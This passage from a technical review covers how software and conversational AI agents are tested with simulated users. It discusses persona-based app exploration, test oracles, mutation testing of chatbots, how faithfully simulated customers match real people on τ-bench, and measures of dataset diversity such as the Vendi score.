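Some of the bugs are clearly connected to a persona's habits. An agent that worked methodically through the alarm app switched off an alarm, changed its type and saved it. The alarm could no longer be opened or deleted. Three agents that typed long text found that it covered a "Send" button, a fault that a tester who typed only short messages would not see.

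Yu and colleagues conclude that the additional crashes came from variety rather than repetition, but their similarity measurements suggest that variety may not be the only cause. They compared the paths that agents took through the apps, on a scale where 1 means identical. Repeated runs of the same persona often scored around 0.9, but repeated runs of Persona X scored between 0.31 and 0.7. This is about the same as the similarity between two of the personas, which scored between 0.27 and 0.67 when compared with each other. The personas may also have found more crashes because they directed agents towards useful actions, such as entering invalid text.

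For a chatbot, the simulated user types messages instead of tapping buttons. *ChatChecker* (2025) gives a language model a persona and a description of the chatbot. Some of the personas are deliberately uncooperative. The prompt also tells the simulated user to end the conversation if it makes no progress, which guards against the endless exchanges that occurred in CAMEL.

### Covering the features in 5,000 real reviews

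*Towards Comprehensive Mobile Application Testing for User-centric Feature Coverage* (Son, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses public reviews to measure whether a test reached the things users care about, which counting crashes or screens does not show. The researchers collected the store description and 500 user reviews for each of ten popular apps, including Amazon Shopping, Discord and Dropbox. They removed complaints about matters such as prices and deliveries, which left 3,012 features. About 85% of these came from negative reviews.

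Their testing system, ECS, works in three stages:

1. An agent explores the app. It starts with a list of screens taken from the app's files and has to try to visit each one.
2. A language model turns the record of each visit into "critical user journeys", which pair a user's goal with the steps for reaching it, such as adding an item to the cart from the search results.
3. A model with a persona receives 16 randomly chosen journeys and writes imaginary app reviews about them. The reviews are supposed to combine journeys into more complex features.

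The personas therefore affect only the imaginary reviews in the last stage and never operate the app. A model creates 40 to 50 personas from real reviews of a different app, so that complaints about the tested app do not leak into the test.

To calculate coverage, a language model reduces both the tests and the real reviews to neutral descriptions of features. "Cannot add items to the cart", for instance, becomes "Add-to-cart functionality". A second model call then decides whether any of the five most similar tests covers each feature from the reviews. The neutral descriptions make the comparison possible, but they omit the fault the user reported. A test that adds an item successfully counts as covering the feature even if it would never reproduce the user's problem, so the score measures which features the tests address rather than how many bugs they find.

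ECS covered 64.1% of the features, compared with 40.3% for DroidAgent, an earlier testing system based on language models. However, ECS used 17,188 tests and DroidAgent used 2,056. With the same number of tests as DroidAgent, ECS still covered 58.0%.

Personas account for only a small part of that lead. Son and colleagues repeated the third stage with different kinds of persona, with and without real reviews of another app as examples in the prompt:

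| Persona | Coverage without example reviews | With example reviews |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.1% | 54.2% |
| Always lenient | 49.0% | 54.7% |
| Always angry | 55.5% | 51.4% |
| Varied | 54.2% | 58.0% |

Varied personas added about four percentage points in both columns. Other settings changed the score by similar amounts, without a clear pattern. Coverage was 53.4% with 100 batches of journeys, 52.4% with 200, 58.0% with 400 and 55.8% with 800. Since there is only one score for each setting, the four-point gain could be partly due to chance.

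Access to more screens made a larger difference. When the researchers limited ECS to the screens that DroidAgent had visited, its coverage fell to 45.9%. It fell to 46.3% when they stopped asking the model for features that the app *should* have but did not. Such guesses can count as covered features because many reviews complain about missing ones. One Amazon user wanted a button for sorting by price, and the model had described the same feature. Son and colleagues argue that these results are valuable, and that a guess counts only if a real user has reported the feature. But testers cannot test a missing feature, so this part of the score measures how well the model anticipates what users want.

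Many of the 1,081 features that ECS missed depend on state that builds up over time. To discover that a video app forgets the user's place, for example, a tester has to watch part of a video, close the app and reopen it. ECS cannot compare what happens before and after because it treats each exploration as a separate session. It also missed features that span several screens, such as sharing a calendar event with guests, and gestures such as pinching to zoom. The largest named group, with 259 missed features, concerned shopping, payments and advertising. Human reviewers complain about aggressive subscription offers, whereas the agent tended to close them as a normal part of using the app. Son and colleagues sorted the missed features by keyword, so the group sizes are approximate.

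### Deciding whether the program was right

The *oracle problem* is the difficulty of determining the correct result for every input. Most research on using language models to create oracles focuses on assertions, lines of code that state what must be true at a certain point in a program. In the overview *Large Language Models for Software Testing* (2025), 58% of the contributions on oracles generate assertions and 19% generate metamorphic relations, which compare the results of several runs.

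A crash is the simplest oracle because it is wrong whatever the user was trying to do, as is freezing or running out of memory. Alshahwan and colleagues chose crashes to avoid having to define correct behaviour for a whole social network. As a result, they could not detect a message sent to the wrong person or a post visible to strangers, as long as the app kept running.

#### Past behaviour as the standard

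Meta has also taken expected results from the platform's own history. Tuli, Bojarczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Simulation-Driven Automated End-to-End Test and Oracle Inference*, describe ALPACAS, a tool that tests how Facebook and Instagram handle reports of harmful content. It takes five values from a real case in the company's logs: the date, the type of content, the labels in the user's report, the reviewer's decision and the platform's response. It then replays the case with bots:

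1. One bot posts content of the same type, such as a photo.
2. Another bot reports it with the same labels, such as "bullying".
3. The platform should create a task for a reviewer.
4. A bot in the role of the reviewer enters the original decision.
5. The platform should respond as it did in the real case, for example by deleting the photo.

The test passes if the review task exists and the platform's response matches the logged one. From about 3 million logged cases, ALPACAS produced 2,464 candidate tests. The researchers ran these repeatedly and kept 39 that gave stable results, with an average pass rate of 99.84%. This rate shows that the tests rarely fail by accident, but not how many faults they can find. The candidate pool covered 24.1% of violation types on average, up from 3.5% with engineers' handwritten tests.

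The method assumes that the earlier behaviour was correct. Tuli and colleagues explicitly rely on the accuracy of the human reviewers. If the platform had always responded wrongly to a certain decision, the test would fail when somebody corrected the mistake. Such tests are best at detecting unintended changes.

#### Metamorphic relations

Testers can often say how two results should be related even if they do not know either result. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) gives the example of squaring a number, where x₁ = −x₂ implies x₁² = x₂². If a program returns different squares for 7 and −7, the tester can tell it is wrong without knowing that the answer is 49. Such a rule is called a metamorphic relation and has the form R_i ⇒ R_o, meaning that if the relation R_i holds between the inputs, R_o must hold between the outputs. T. Y. Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu proposed the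 method, metamorphic testing, in 1998.

A typical relation for language software is that a paraphrased question should receive an equivalent answer. One relation can produce any number of tests without anyone labelling the correct answers. Terragni's group collected 191 such relations from earlier research, implemented 36 and ran about 560,000 tests on three language models (GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2). On average, 18% of the tests failed, and the rate reached 80% for one relation.

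Many of these failures were false alarms. The group checked 937 of the failures by hand, and only about 62% were real faults. A paraphrase can change the meaning of a question, and a spelling mistake can turn one word into another. The test also needs a way to decide whether two differently worded answers are equivalent, and this comparison can be wrong. False alarms create extra work because a developer has to investigate each one. Terragni suggests running the same tests after every change to a model or prompt and checking whether the failure rate changes, which does not require every alarm to be real.

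A metamorphic relation can also miss a fault. If a travel assistant books the same wrong flight for both versions of a request, the results agree and the test passes.

#### The final state of a database

When software carries out a task, the tester can check what it changed and ignore how it worded its answers. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) combines this idea with reworded requests. The tester might ask an AI agent to book a certain flight, then repeat the request with synonyms, another date format or the details in a different order. The agent may take different steps each time, but the booking should be the same. Code then checks the database to confirm, for example, that the reservation's status is "confirmed" and the passenger's name is correct.

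This avoids the false alarms that come from comparing sentences. In Gupta's experiment, however, the code already contains the correct result for each task, so the rewording provides more inputs and the database check is the oracle. A purely metamorphic test would compare the two bookings without needing the correct flight, so it would be useful where nobody had specified the correct result.

The experiment covered 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Agents based on Gemini 2.0 Flash completed 155 of 160 runs (96.9%) with the original wording and 141 of 160 (88.1%) with stronger changes, which also included irrelevant details and corrections in the middle of a request. Half of the runs also included artificial technical faults, such as timeouts. The study is small and newer models may do better, but the results show that testing only one wording per task can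 overestimate reliability.

Gupta counts a run as successful based on the initial and final states alone, which can miss a serious error in between. For example, a support agent that changes the right address without verifying the caller leaves the same address in the database as one that follows the procedure. Burdisso and colleagues' call-centre test caught this kind of error because its code also checked the order of the tool calls.

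#### A language model as judge

Some results, such as the helpfulness of an answer or the appearance of a screen, have no fixed form that code can check. A language model can judge these, but if it judges wrongly, the test result is wrong too. The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) covers a method that asks a model about an assertion and its logical counterpart, repeats the questions and combines the answers. On 9,482 pairs of documentation and tests, the method had a precision of 0.72 (28% of the cases it flagged were wrong) and a recall of 0.48 (it missed slightly more than half of the cases it should have flagged).

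A coverage score can change with the model used as the judge, even if the original judge agreed with people on a small sample. In Son and colleagues' study, the judge agreed with human decisions on 93 of 100 pairs of features. But when Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, the coverage of the same ECS tests fell from 58.0% to 46.8%. DroidAgent's coverage hardly changed, from 40.3% to 39.3%, so ECS's lead shrank from about 18 percentage points to 7.5. ECS scored higher with every judge, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the size of the difference.

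### Grading the tests with deliberate faults

If a test suite finds no problems, either the software is sound or the tests are poor. *Mutation testing* helps tell which. A program makes many copies of the software, called mutants, each with one small fault. A test suite "kills" a mutant if at least one test fails on it. Because the number of faults is known, the method could also fairly compare simulated users with and without personas.

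In *MUTABOT*, Urrico, Clerissi and Mariani (2024) developed the method for chatbots that perform fixed tasks, such as booking an appointment. Developers build these chatbots from *intents* (the goals a user may have), parameters (details such as a date) and conversation flows. Their tool, MutaBot, can damage these parts in 24 ways, such as removing an intent, swapping two names or making a required detail optional. MutaBot originally worked with Google's Dialogflow platform. In *Towards Multi-Platform Mutation Testing of Task-based Chatbots*, Clerissi, Masserini and colleagues (2025) extended it to another platform, Rasa, with 11 kinds of fault.

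Some mutants behave exactly like the original. For example, changing an intent's priority has no effect if it is the chatbot's only intent that fits a request. No test can kill these "equivalent" mutants, so the researchers identified and excluded them by hand. Mutants too damaged to run are also excluded. The score is K / (G − B − E), where K is the number of killed mutants, G the number generated, B the number broken and E the number equivalent. For a customer-service chatbot, the score was 31 / (102 − 12 − 18) = 43%.

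The researchers used the score to grade Botium, a widely used tool that generates test conversations from a chatbot's own files:

| Chatbot | Platform | Usable mutants | Killed by Botium's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment scheduler | Dialogflow | 22 | 36% |
| Home devices | Dialogflow | 70 | 37% |
| Nutrition | Dialogflow | 32 | 28% |
| Rock Paper Scissors | Rasa | 25 | 48% |
| Pizza orders | Rasa | 35 | 77% |
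| Customer service | Rasa | 72 | 43% |

The inserted faults were different on Rasa, so the higher scores there do not mean that the tests were better. Botium usually detected a missing intent. On Dialogflow, it killed none of the mutants with damaged parameters and at most 14% of those with damaged input values.

Two examples from Rasa show why faults survived. In one mutant of the Rock Paper Scissors bot, a player says "Paper" and the bot replies "You chose None". Botium accepted this because it checks whether the bot recognised the intent and cannot check the content of the reply precisely. The oracle failed here, so longer or more varied conversations would not have helped. In a mutant of the pizza bot, the customer chooses home delivery but the bot never asks for an address. Botium missed this fault because none of its short conversations reached that point. A simulated customer who wanted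 a pizza delivered could have reached it, but the test would still need an oracle that could detect the missing question.

Generated tests can also contain wrong expectations. Rapisarda, Clerissi and colleagues (2025), in *Test Case Generation for Dialogflow Task-Based Chatbots*, found that only 61% of Botium's tests for seven chatbots were correct. The rest could fail even when the chatbot did nothing wrong. The researchers' own tool, CTG, starts with Botium's conversations, tries other phrasings and choices, and records the chatbot's replies as the expected ones. This raised the share of correct tests to 95%, and CTG killed the most mutants for five of the seven chatbots. "Correct" here means that a test matches the chatbot's present behaviour. If the pizza bot already fails to ask for the address when CTG records its replies, the tests will treat that omission as correct.

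## How closely simulated users match real ones

The faults that a simulated user finds in a chatbot depend on how that user behaves. A customer who volunteers an address, for example, will never expose a chatbot that forgets to ask for one. *Fidelity* is how closely simulated behaviour matches that of the real people it stands for. Researchers measure it at four levels:

- Single utterances: does a message read as if a person had written it?
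- Populations: does a group of simulated users behave like a group of real ones, with as many terse or impatient people?
- Effects on the tested system: does the system succeed as often with simulated users as with real ones?
- Ratings: do simulated users judge the system as real users do?

A simulator can do well at one level and badly at another. A thousand natural-sounding messages could all come from unusually patient customers.

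Matching real users is also different from staying true to a persona. In *PersonaEval*, Liu, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a language model try out and rate several surveys, chatbots and websites, playing 50 personas for each. Human judges found the behaviour largely consistent with the personas. Personas who worked as nail professionals gave a beauty-product chatbot low ratings, but nobody has checked whether real nail professionals would do the same, and Liu and colleagues leave the comparison with human data to future work.

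Some "realism" scores don't compare simulated users with real ones. Karthikeyan (2025), in *Agentic Persona Control and Task State Tracking for Realistic User Simulation*, simulates restaurant guests and scores how much their mood and ordering style vary. A guest gets the full score of 1 if these change in 20% of pairs of consecutive messages, and 0.5 if they change in 10%. The 20% target comes from the general idea that people vary moderately, not from measurements of restaurant guests, so a high score shows only that the simulator matches the formula.

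### The τ-bench customer-service test

Much of the evidence on fidelity comes from a benchmark that Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, designed to test AI agents in customer service. Each task works as follows:

1. A language model receives a description of a customer and a goal, such as returning an air purifier.
2. The simulated customer talks to the agent, which has tools for looking up and changing orders and must follow the company's rules.
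3. When the conversation ends, code compares the database with the correct final state. It also checks whether the agent gave the customer all the required information.

The benchmark has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. Yao and colleagues also introduced a measure of reliability, pass^k, the chance that an agent completes the same task in all k attempts. In 2024, GPT-4o completed fewer than half of the tasks, and its pass^8 in retail was below 25%. Agents have improved greatly since then, but the design is still useful for studying how closely simulated users match real ones, because a person can take the simulated customer's place while the task, the agent and the database check stay the same.

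### People in the customer's role

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, made this replacement for all 165 tasks. The title borrows a term from robotics, where a robot may work in simulation and fail in the physical world. The researchers recruited 451 paid participants in the United States through the website Prolific. Three separate groups each covered every task once, producing 495 conversations. The agent was always GPT-5.2. The researchers then had 31 language models play the same customers. Four of these models had been specially trained to imitate users or to sound human.

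The researchers compared behaviour in four areas:

- Communication style, such as politeness and the length of messages.
- Information, such as how much the customer reveals at the start.
- Clarification, such as expressing doubt or asking what the agent means.
- Reaction to errors, such as showing frustration, accusing the agent or trying another approach.

Word lists and text patterns supplied the counts for each behaviour. If M is the simulator's value and H the human one, their similarity is the Dice coefficient:

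Dice = 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H) × 100

Identical values give 100. People used polite words such as "please" in 15.3% of their messages, and GPT-4o did so in 49.0%. The score is 2 × 15.3 / (15.3 + 49.0) × 100 = 47.6. The table applies the same calculation to three other behaviours:

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o | Dice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% | 6.7 |
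| Polite words | 15.3% | 49.0% | 47.6 |
| A change of approach | 8.4% | 19.1% | 61.1 |
| Expressions of doubt | 7.3% | 14.6% | 66.7 |

The score for an area is the average over its behaviours, which gives rare behaviours a lot of weight. In a smaller comparison on 50 of the tasks, people asked clarifying questions in 0.8% of their messages and GPT-5-mini never did. The Dice score for that behaviour is 0, although the difference is less than one percentage point. The formula also compares only averages. If half of all real customers were always polite and half never were, a simulator whose customers were each polite half of the time would still score 100.

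To compare effects on the agent, Zhou and colleagues sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty and calculated the *expected calibration error*:

ECE = Σ_b (|S_b| / N) × |p_sim(b) − p_human(b)|

Here |S_b| is the number of tasks at level b, N is the total number of tasks, and the two p values are the agent's success rates with the simulator and with people. Suppose half of the tasks are easy and half are hard. The agent completes 90% of the easy ones with the simulator and 80% with people, but 30% of the hard ones with the simulator and 40% with people. These differences cancel out in the overall success rate, which is 60% in both cases, but not in the ECE, which is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.1.

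For the ratings, people and models filled in the same survey about the same conversations. The rating score is 100 minus the average difference between them, as a percentage of the scale. The *User-Sim Index* is the average of the four behaviour scores, (1 − ECE) × 100 and the rating score. The best simulator was DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model:

(45.1 + 86.6 + 74.5 + 87.6 + 88.1 + 74.3) / 6 = 76.0

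The human participants scored 92.7, not 100, when the researchers compared the three groups with one another, because different people handle the same task differently. The index hides large differences between its parts. DeepSeek's lowest score was for communication style, where no model exceeded 60.8 and people scored 87.4.

### An "easy mode" for agents

In one task, a customer named Daiki Johnson wants to return an air purifier. The agent asked for a name, a postcode and, if possible, the order number, and the human participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". When the agent could not find the account, the participant tried a username, and later could not say which order it was. The participant sent eight messages in all. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered the agent's question in full sentences, said it did not remember the order number, and needed three messages.

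The simulators also tended to reveal more at the start. In the comparison on 50 tasks, GPT-5-mini put 43% of its words into the first two messages, compared with 32% for people. An agent that talks to a simulated customer like this rarely has to work with incomplete information.

Simulated customers seldom challenged the agent. In an airline task, the agent opened the wrong booking. The human participant replied "No" and twice wrote "Wrong reservation", whereas GPT-4o, simulating the customer, apologised and suggested how the agent could proceed. Real customers sometimes called the agent ridiculous or useless, and simulated customers did so less often.

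An agent can complete more tasks with simulated users than with real ones, which Zhou and colleagues call an "easy mode". In their study, the agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. Most of the general-purpose models used as simulators produced a higher completion rate than people did.

Simulated users also rated the agent too generously. The researchers looked more closely at GPT-5.1, whose rating score was near the average. When asked whether the agent seemed human (no, partially or yes), GPT-5.1 answered 1.11 steps higher than people on average, or 55% of the scale. It also rated its willingness to use the agent again 0.83 steps higher on a five-step scale, but it rated task completion slightly lower than people did, by 0.15 steps.

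People also disagreed with the database check. They rated 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check as successful, and 33% of those that passed it as unsuccessful or only partly successful. Either the people or the check can be wrong. A customer can leave satisfied without noticing that the agent changed the wrong item. An agent that correctly refuses a forbidden request may pass the check even though the customer did not get what they wanted.

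The human conversations are an imperfect standard. The participants were paid to play assigned customers and had not lost any money themselves, so they may have reacted differently from people with real complaints. All lived in the United States, and 89% named English as their main language. The researchers also kept only the conversations that GPT-5 rated acceptable. In a trial on 51 conversations, it rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher had accepted. If it tended to reject careless or unusual customers, the remaining ones would be more careful and more typical than real customers.

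Some τ-bench tasks have known faults, which can distort the success rates even though people and simulators faced the same tasks. The scores for reactions to errors are based on all of a customer's messages, not only those that follow an agent's error. There is less doubt about the gap in communication style, because it is large and visible in simple counts such as message length.

### Differences between groups of users

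A simulator can match one group of people better than another. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested this with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, using 18 retail tasks from τ-bench and GPT-4o as the agent. They recruited about 40 people for most combinations of age group and dialect or country. The American participants were white speakers of Standard American English or Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE).

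GPT-4o also played the simulated customer. The researchers ran each task five times and chose three tasks for each possible number of successes, from none to five. The simulated success rate therefore averages 50% by design. The rates with people were:

| Participants | Success rate | Calibration error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, AAVE, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
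| US, Standard American English, 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| US, AAVE, 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The simulated average is almost the same as the rate for speakers of Standard American English and about 11 points above the rate for AAVE speakers. A company that tested only with the simulator would not find out that its agent served one group worse. The difference between the dialects remained statistically significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The differences between countries were not significant. The oldest AAVE group had only 22 members, so its exact rate is uncertain.

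One common error was to take the right action with the wrong details, such as returning the wrong item. This happened in 39.0% of conversations with AAVE speakers, 25.2% of those with Standard American English speakers and 32.2% of the simulated ones. The researchers had removed cues about identity from the task descriptions and did not ask the simulator to imitate any group. The experiment therefore measured how well one default customer represents everyone. It did not test whether a simulator with suitable personas would do better.

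The calibration errors probably overstate the mismatch, because Seshadri and colleagues used the same five simulated runs to sort the tasks and to measure the simulator's success rate. On tasks that the agent had failed in all five runs, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with American participants. But the agent may have failed some of those tasks by chance and would have succeeded in further simulated runs too. This bias cannot explain the gap between the dialects, because both groups worked on the same set of tasks.

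The researchers also read 45 failed human conversations and 45 failed simulated ones to decide who had caused each failure. They held the customer alone responsible in 62.2% of the human conversations and 40.0% of the simulated ones, and the agent alone responsible in 24.5% and 48.9%, respectively. A developer who relied on simulation would therefore spend more effort on the agent's execution and less on handling misunderstandings. Some of the human errors may come from the experiment itself, because participants can overlook a line in their written assignments, which real customers don't have.

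The choice of model for the simulated customer also affects the agent's measured success rate. With the same agent and all 115 retail tasks, the success rate was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. The newer model may be a more capable customer, or it may have seen the benchmark's tasks during training. Two companies could therefore report results about nine points apart for the same agent if they used different models as the customer.

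### Why a good assistant can be a poor user

In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) argue that training a model to be an assistant makes it worse at simulating users. Developers train assistants to be thorough, clear and agreeable, while real users write short messages, leave things out and insist on what they want.

In one test, a simulated user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replies that it doesn't know and asks the user for the answer. A real user would have no reason to know it either. GPT-4o, playing the user, avoided answering its own question only 39% of the time, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini avoided it 80% of the time. In another test, the assistant offered to change the subject. GPT-4o kept to its original question 71% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 89%.

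Zhou and colleagues' scores also show that a model's ability as an assistant is a poor guide to how well it simulates users. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7 on the User-Sim Index, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. But among OpenAI's models, newer ones tended to score higher, from 62.1 for GPT-3.5 to 73.5 for GPT-5.1.

Naous and colleagues trained a *user language model*, which learns to write the user's side of a conversation, on 343,951 real conversations between people and ChatGPT. GPT-4o wrote a general summary of what each user wanted, such as help with a piece of code. The model learned to write each of the user's messages from this summary and the conversation so far, and to produce an end marker after the assistant's last reply. Training worked better when it started from a model that had not already been trained as an assistant.

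The resulting model, UserLM-8b, has eight billion parameters. It avoided answering its own question 94% of the time. It was also much better than GPT-4o at stopping where a real user had stopped, scoring 63.5 out of 100 compared with 1.4. An AI-text detector rated its opening messages 80% likely to be human-written on average, compared with 90% for real users' messages and 3% for GPT-4o's.

The researchers then had each simulator play a user asking GPT-4o for help with 65 programming and maths tasks. The assistant scored 74.6% when GPT-4o also played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. The researchers consider the lower score more realistic, but they did not run the same tasks with people. UserLM-8b also gave the assistant less of the required information (about 76%, compared with 85% for GPT-4o) and often added requirements that were not in the original task, so some of the failures may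 have come from incomplete or altered tasks.

On τ-bench, UserLM-8b scored 62.0 on the User-Sim Index, well below many ordinary assistants. It gave 4.8 names, numbers and other identifiers per message, compared with 2.6 for people, and sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent. The other three specialised models scored between 46.9 and 67.2. Zhou and colleagues attribute the specialised models' low success rates to difficulty in following complex role descriptions. UserLM-8b was trained to pursue a general aim in a chat with ChatGPT. Playing a τ-bench customer requires keeping to a detailed set of facts about orders and accounts as well as writing naturally.

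### Less cooperative simulators

Zhou and colleagues tested whether a new prompt could make GPT-5-mini behave more like a real customer on 50 tasks. The prompt told it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and show frustration after errors. Politeness fell from 44% of messages to 28%, closer to the human 11%. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human 6%, and the model's already excessive use of dashes increased. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. The experiment covered only one prompt and one model, so a better prompt might still work.

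#### Personas selected for human-like behaviour

Instead of writing the prompt by hand, Chopra, Ghate and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, let a program search for one. The search repeats four steps:

1. A program writes several personas for each task, which describe how the customer communicates but leave the goal unchanged.
2. Simulated customers with these personas talk to the agent.
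3. The conversations receive a score. One part is a classifier's estimate of how likely each customer is to be human, based on 19 features such as message length and politeness. Another part rewards personas that together cover the range of real behaviour.
4. A language model reads the scores and sample conversations, then rewrites the program.

The successful programs gave concrete instructions, such as leaving the order number out of the first message or answering only one question at a time. The table compares results for τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, and for conversations based on WildChat, a collection of real chats with ChatGPT. "Similarity" is the average of the four behaviour scores from the User-Sim Index.

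| Measure | Default simulator | Evolved personas | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail tasks, classifier's estimate | 0.11 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| Retail tasks, similarity | 35.1 | 76.5 | 87.8 |
| WildChat tasks, classifier's estimate | 0.07 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| WildChat tasks, similarity | 37.3 | 49.7 | 81.4 |

The retail results are strong on both measures. On WildChat, the classifier could no longer tell the simulated users from people, but the simulated users' average behaviour was still far from human. The search had optimised the classifier's estimate, and a high value on that measure alone can be misleading.

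In a blind test on the retail tasks, 16 judges labelled the evolved users human 80.4% of the time across 87 conversations, compared with 80.0% for real people and 46.5% for the default simulator. Chopra and colleagues also report that agents trained partly on conversations with the evolved users completed more tasks with live participants. The method needs real conversations from the same field, so it cannot help with a product that nobody has used yet.

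#### Personas built from 23 settings

PayPal's customer-service simulator gives developers direct control over the simulated user. Khedar, Eshita and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Tier Persona Vector for Controllable User Simulation in Agentic Evaluation*, describe each user by 6 demographic attributes, 12 traits such as patience, and 5 emotional states. Each trait is a number between 0 and 1. The program takes this number from one of eight profiles, adds a small random amount and translates the result into an instruction for a low, medium or high level of the trait. The emotional states depend on the situation; a disputed payment, for example, raises frustration by 0.25 and lowers trust by 0.20. These states stay fixed during the conversation, so a simulated customer does not become angrier when the agent fails.

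In 49,331 conversations, agents achieved the user's goal 51.2% of the time with budget-conscious users and 67.0% of the time with the easiest user profile. Vague opening messages made the tasks harder. With error-prone users, the success rate fell from 61.2% for simple openings to 36.5% for vague ones.

These differences show that the settings change the agent's results. Khedar and colleagues also say that the model faithfully reproduces how difficult real customers are, but they publish no comparison with real customers and acknowledge that people have not yet judged how realistic the messages are. They also give inconsistent figures for one of the main effects, the gap between profiles in following the booking procedure, which is 15 to 20 percentage points in one place and about 23 in another.

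#### Personas selected to expose failures

In *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints*, Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead use a method called TIPER to search for personas that make a particular agent fail. A language model reads the agent's conversations, identifies a possible weakness and rewrites the persona to exploit it. The task must remain solvable, so the simulated user may be vague or slow but may not change the goal or invent facts. The search discards a persona if too many failures come from the simulated user breaking these rules.

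With GPT-5.4 as the agent, the chosen personas lowered the success rate in all 12 settings, by 5.8 to 33.7 percentage points. The largest drop was on maths problems, from 89.9% to 56.2%. The drops in banking, retail and airline tasks were small enough that they could be due to chance. Many of the personas gave little information at a time or made one request after another. The agents often responded by trusting an unverified statement or stopping before considering all the options.

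TIPER does not reward human-like behaviour, yet its simulated users scored slightly higher on the User-Sim Index than the default ones (73.1 against 67.5 for airline tasks, and 74.3 against 72.0 for retail). Retail users given a fixed instruction from an earlier project to write in fragments scored 79.6. Real people scored 90.7 for airline tasks and 92.5 for retail. Short, incomplete messages are apparently common among real customers and difficult for agents.

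The effect of a persona depends on which model plays it. The personas that the search found with GPT-5.4 lowered success on telecom tasks by 25.3 points when GPT-5.4 played them, but by less than 5 points when other models did. A complete description of a test therefore includes both the persona and the model that played it.

### When a test needs realistic users

Testers who only want to find faults don't need realistic simulated users, because a crash is a fault however strange the user who caused it. In tests of conversational agents, however, the simulated user must at least keep to the task. If a simulated customer gives an order number that contradicts its instructions, the agent may change the wrong order, and the database check will count the error against the agent. Xie and colleagues examined 872 conversations from τ-Trait, an earlier benchmark with impatient, confused and otherwise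 difficult users. In 28.0% of them, the simulated user made an error serious enough to affect the task. TIPER's stricter rules worked much better. Human reviewers checked 150 of its failures, judged 148 of the tasks valid, and identified an error by the agent in 143 of those. These errors are weaknesses in the agent even if few real customers behave like the persona.

To estimate an agent's success rate, a simulator must also match how common each kind of user is. Suppose an agent succeeds with 80% of talkative customers and 50% of terse ones, and a fifth of real customers are terse. Its true success rate is 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 50% = 74%. A simulator that produces only talkative customers would give 80%, even if every conversation were believable. TIPER's success rates have the same limitation because its search deliberately selects difficult users. Developers also need to know how often each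 fault would occur in practice to decide which to repair first.

Comparing two agents requires less realism if the simulator inflates both their scores equally, but it may not. An agent that is good at asking for missing information gains little from that skill when a simulated customer provides everything at once, so it could lose to an agent that would do worse with people. Zhou and colleagues tested only one agent with human participants, so their experiment cannot show whether agents rank in the same order with simulated users as with people. They recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check the order.

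## How much variety simulated data contains

The *diversity* of a dataset is how many different kinds of case it contains. A thousand simulated support calls can all be believable but add little diversity if they are all about forgotten passwords, so a developer looking for new faults gains little from the thousandth call.

Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, use a division of diversity into three components that originally comes from outside language research:

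- *Variety* is the number of kinds, such as forgotten passwords, disputed payments and lost parcels.
- *Balance* is how evenly the items fall into those kinds.
- *Disparity* is how much the kinds differ. A lost parcel has more in common with a late parcel than with a hacked account.

A diverse dataset may not be faithful to real use. If 70% of a company's calls are about passwords, a dataset with equal numbers of each kind of call misrepresents the workload. A diverse dataset can also lack rare cases. For example, it may cover hundreds of common problems but omit customers who can't receive a security code by text message because they only have a landline.

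### Distinct phrases and the Vendi score

The simplest diversity scores measure only variation in wording, by counting *n-grams*, which are sequences of n words. The usual score is the number of distinct n-grams divided by the total number. Two copies of the message "my payment failed" contain four two-word sequences, of which two are distinct, so the score is 0.5. The pair "my payment failed" and "the transfer bounced" scores 1, the maximum, although both customers may have the same problem.

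Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, start from similarity instead. The user of the score chooses a function that compares two documents and gives 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. For n documents, the results fill a table K with n rows and n columns. A program divides K by n and calculates its eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ. These numbers add up to 1, and each is roughly the share of the collection that varies in one independent direction. (The similarity function must be positive semidefinite, a technical condition that rules out negative eigenvalues.) The score is:

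VS = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

Eigenvalues of 0 contribute nothing to the sum. The part in brackets is the Shannon entropy, which is larger when the shares are more even, and the exponential turns it into an effective number of different documents. Four documents can give these results:

| Four documents | Eigenvalues of K/4 | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| All identical | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Three identical, one unrelated | 3/4, 1/4, 0, 0 | 1.75 |
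| Two identical pairs, unrelated to each other | 1/2, 1/2, 0, 0 | 2 |
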